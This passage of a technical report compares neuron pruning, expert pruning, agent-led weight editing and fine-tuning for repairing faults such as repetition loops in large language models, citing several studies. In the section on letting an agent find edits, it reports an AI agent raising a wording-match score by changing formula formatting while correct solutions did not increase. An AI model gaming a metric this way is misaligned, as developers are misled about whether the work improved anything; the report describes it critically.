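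Earlier studies had found it better to merge similar experts than to delete some, but those studies measured perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy. Lasby and colleagues found that pruning did better than merging on coding, maths and creative writing. They attribute this to the different errors the two methods cause. The router may give expert A 90% of the weight and expert B 10% for one token, then the opposite for the next. A merged expert can offer only one fixed mixture, so it's wrong for both tokens. Pruning causes an error only on tokens that would have used the deleted expert, and the router keeps full control over the remaining experts.

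Qwen3-Coder-480B and the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 lost no more than 2% of their accuracy at writing code when half of their experts were removed, without any retraining. Very large models can therefore keep nearly all their accuracy on tested tasks after drastic edits. The result doesn't show that pruning can correct a particular fault, since the method removes experts that matter little.

Correcting a fault in a mixture of experts is harder. Deleting a whole expert is a coarse change, and the three-expert edit to Gemma 4 26B did no better than random edits. Lazaridis and colleagues zeroed 100 neurons in that model's smaller feed-forward block, which every token passes through, and the model's school-maths score fell by 34 points. Scoring also needs more data, because each expert sees only some of the tokens. If the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert processes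 about 234 of the 7,500 tokens in 300 vowel prompts, and a rarely used one might process none.

### Shrinking a dense model, and repairing it afterwards

A dense model uses every neuron for every token, so fewer can be removed without harm. SparseGPT, an influential method from 2023, removes individual weights in a way meant to preserve each layer's output. It leaves scattered zeros, which save time or memory only with special software or hardware. Later methods delete whole neurons, layers, or rows and columns of the weight matrices.

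Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, deleted 5% to 35% of the neurons in every feed-forward block of four Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths or programming. They chose neurons that were less active on the model's own subject than on general questions and conversation. They then retrained the models with low-rank adapters on about 7,000 problems. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter maths model. "Failures to stop" includes repetition loops and answers that never end.

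| Neurons removed | Accuracy | Accuracy after retraining | Failures to stop | Failures after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | | 0.5% | |
| 10% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 88.3% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 82.9% | 86.1% | 45.7% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 80.6% | 99.7% | 22.8% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 18.1% |

Siam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate pruning up to a threshold of about 15% to 20%, but their own figures don't show such a consistent threshold. In this model, accuracy falls most steeply after 25%, while failures to stop become common at 15%. The 1.5-billion-parameter programming model's score dropped from 62.8% to 47.6% when it lost only 5% of its neurons. The 7-billion-parameter models generally coped better than the small ones, which is encouraging for larger models, but a 405-billion-parameter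 model is about 58 times as large.

The failures to stop matter more here than the exact threshold, because pruning produced the same kind of loop that other researchers have tried to fix by pruning. Accuracy alone would have hidden many of these failures, because some models gave the right answer and then couldn't stop, and Siam and colleagues counted those answers as correct.

Retraining greatly reduced the loops but only partly restored accuracy. At 20% pruning, it recovered less than a third of the accuracy the maths model had lost. Retraining also requires data, so a developer who prunes a dense model usually still has to find training examples.

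In a further test, Siam and colleagues deleted the neurons *most* specific to the task. Removing about 10% of them completely destroyed the models' performance. Searching for influential neurons to delete, as in the search for copying neurons, carries a similar risk, which is one reason it needs so much testing.

### Letting an agent find the edit

Finding an edit may soon take much less human work. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent full access to the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and let it evaluate up to 50 edits. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote its own analysis code, and worked on a laptop and a second computer with consumer GPUs.

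The agent needed surprisingly few evaluations. It used 2 to 5 in each of the six runs where it had to improve the model, and 6 to 11 in each of the six where it had to prune as many neurons as possible. If an agent could search a very large model with as few evaluations, the search would become a minor expense.

However, the agent improved only what it was told to improve. In one task, the score measured how closely the model's solutions to differential equations matched the wording of a reference answer. The agent raised the score on unseen second-order equations by 24% to 32% by changing how the model wrote its formulas, such as where it put braces, but the share of correct solutions didn't rise. In the other task, recognising emotions in short comments, the edits did improve the model, raising its score from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45. But Koltcov and colleagues reached 0.42 by using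 a standard statistical method to edit weights that the agent had chosen, so the agent's main contribution was finding which weights to edit.

The pruning runs also gave inconsistent results. On the equations, the agent removed 22%, 15% and 12.5% of the neurons in three runs. The last two sets contained more than 30,000 neurons each and had only 86 in common, yet both passed the held-out tests. The 22% version failed one of them. On emotions, the three runs removed 14%, 21% and 55%, and the 55% version failed on held-out data. A developer would therefore have to run the agent several times and test every result on held-out data. Koltcov and colleagues didn't match the computation used by the agent and the standard methods, so it isn't clear which needed less overall.

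The earlier paper *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which a leading language model edited 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it from looping. Qwen's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The experiment did not compare these edits with random ones, which also reduced loops in some of the Gemma models.

### What the same money buys in training

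Fine-tuning takes 6 operations per parameter per token, the same figure used in the scoring estimate. The 32 GPU-hours spent on scoring would be enough to train on 756,000 vowel prompts. Three passes through 10,000 such prompts would take 1.3 GPU-hours. Repeating this with all 27 combinations of settings that Ali and colleagues tested for fine-tuning would take about 34 GPU-hours. The fine-tuned model would then need the same tests as the pruned one.

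Pruning needs much less memory than training every weight. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 TB for this model. That would fill at least 81 GPUs, compared with 11 for scoring. Training low-rank adapters instead removes most of this difference, because the optimizer keeps records only for the small set of added weights.

Preference training takes more compute because the model has to produce its own failures first. Liquid AI needed about an hour on eight GPUs to generate 20,000 training pairs to discourage loops in its 2.6-billion-parameter model, then one to two hours on a single GPU to train it, for a total of 9 to 10 GPU-hours. A model with 405 billion parameters is 156 times as large, so the same procedure might take 1,400 to 1,600 GPU-hours, about as much as the exhaustive search with long answers. It could take much longer if the large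 model seldom loops, because generation continues until there are enough pairs. Editing the model could save a lot of compute if the fault is rare and the developer has a good list of candidate neurons.

### Paying again for the next model

An edit is a list of positions in one set of weights. Neuron 3513 in layer 10 of one Gemma model does not correspond to neuron 3513 in another, so a developer who replaces the model has to repeat the scoring, the search and the tests. Even the same weights can behave differently in different software or on different computers. Lazaridis and colleagues found that two of eight loops in Gemma 4 31B disappeared when the researchers switched from the program that generated the text to the one that computed the scores. In the experiment by Koltcov and colleagues, the same model gave identical answers on two computers for only 70 of 150 problems, although its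 average score hardly changed.

The tools may also need to be rewritten. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares expert pruning with merging on two 30-billion-parameter models, one from Qwen and one from NVIDIA. The existing code for one merging method worked only on models built like Qwen's, so the researchers had to rewrite it for NVIDIA's model, which has a different kind of router, different experts, and some layers that don't use attention.

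Training examples stay useful for longer. A vowel prompt with its correct answer is as useful for the next model as for this one, and so is a set of prompts that tends to cause loops. Preference pairs made from a model's own mistakes become outdated sooner, and Lazaridis and colleagues had to generate new ones for each model. Every new model also needs its own training run, so a reusable dataset mostly saves labour.

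Finally, pruning requires access to the weights. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can't delete its neurons. It can write a better prompt or, if the provider allows it, fine-tune the model on training examples, as outside researchers did with GPT-4o.
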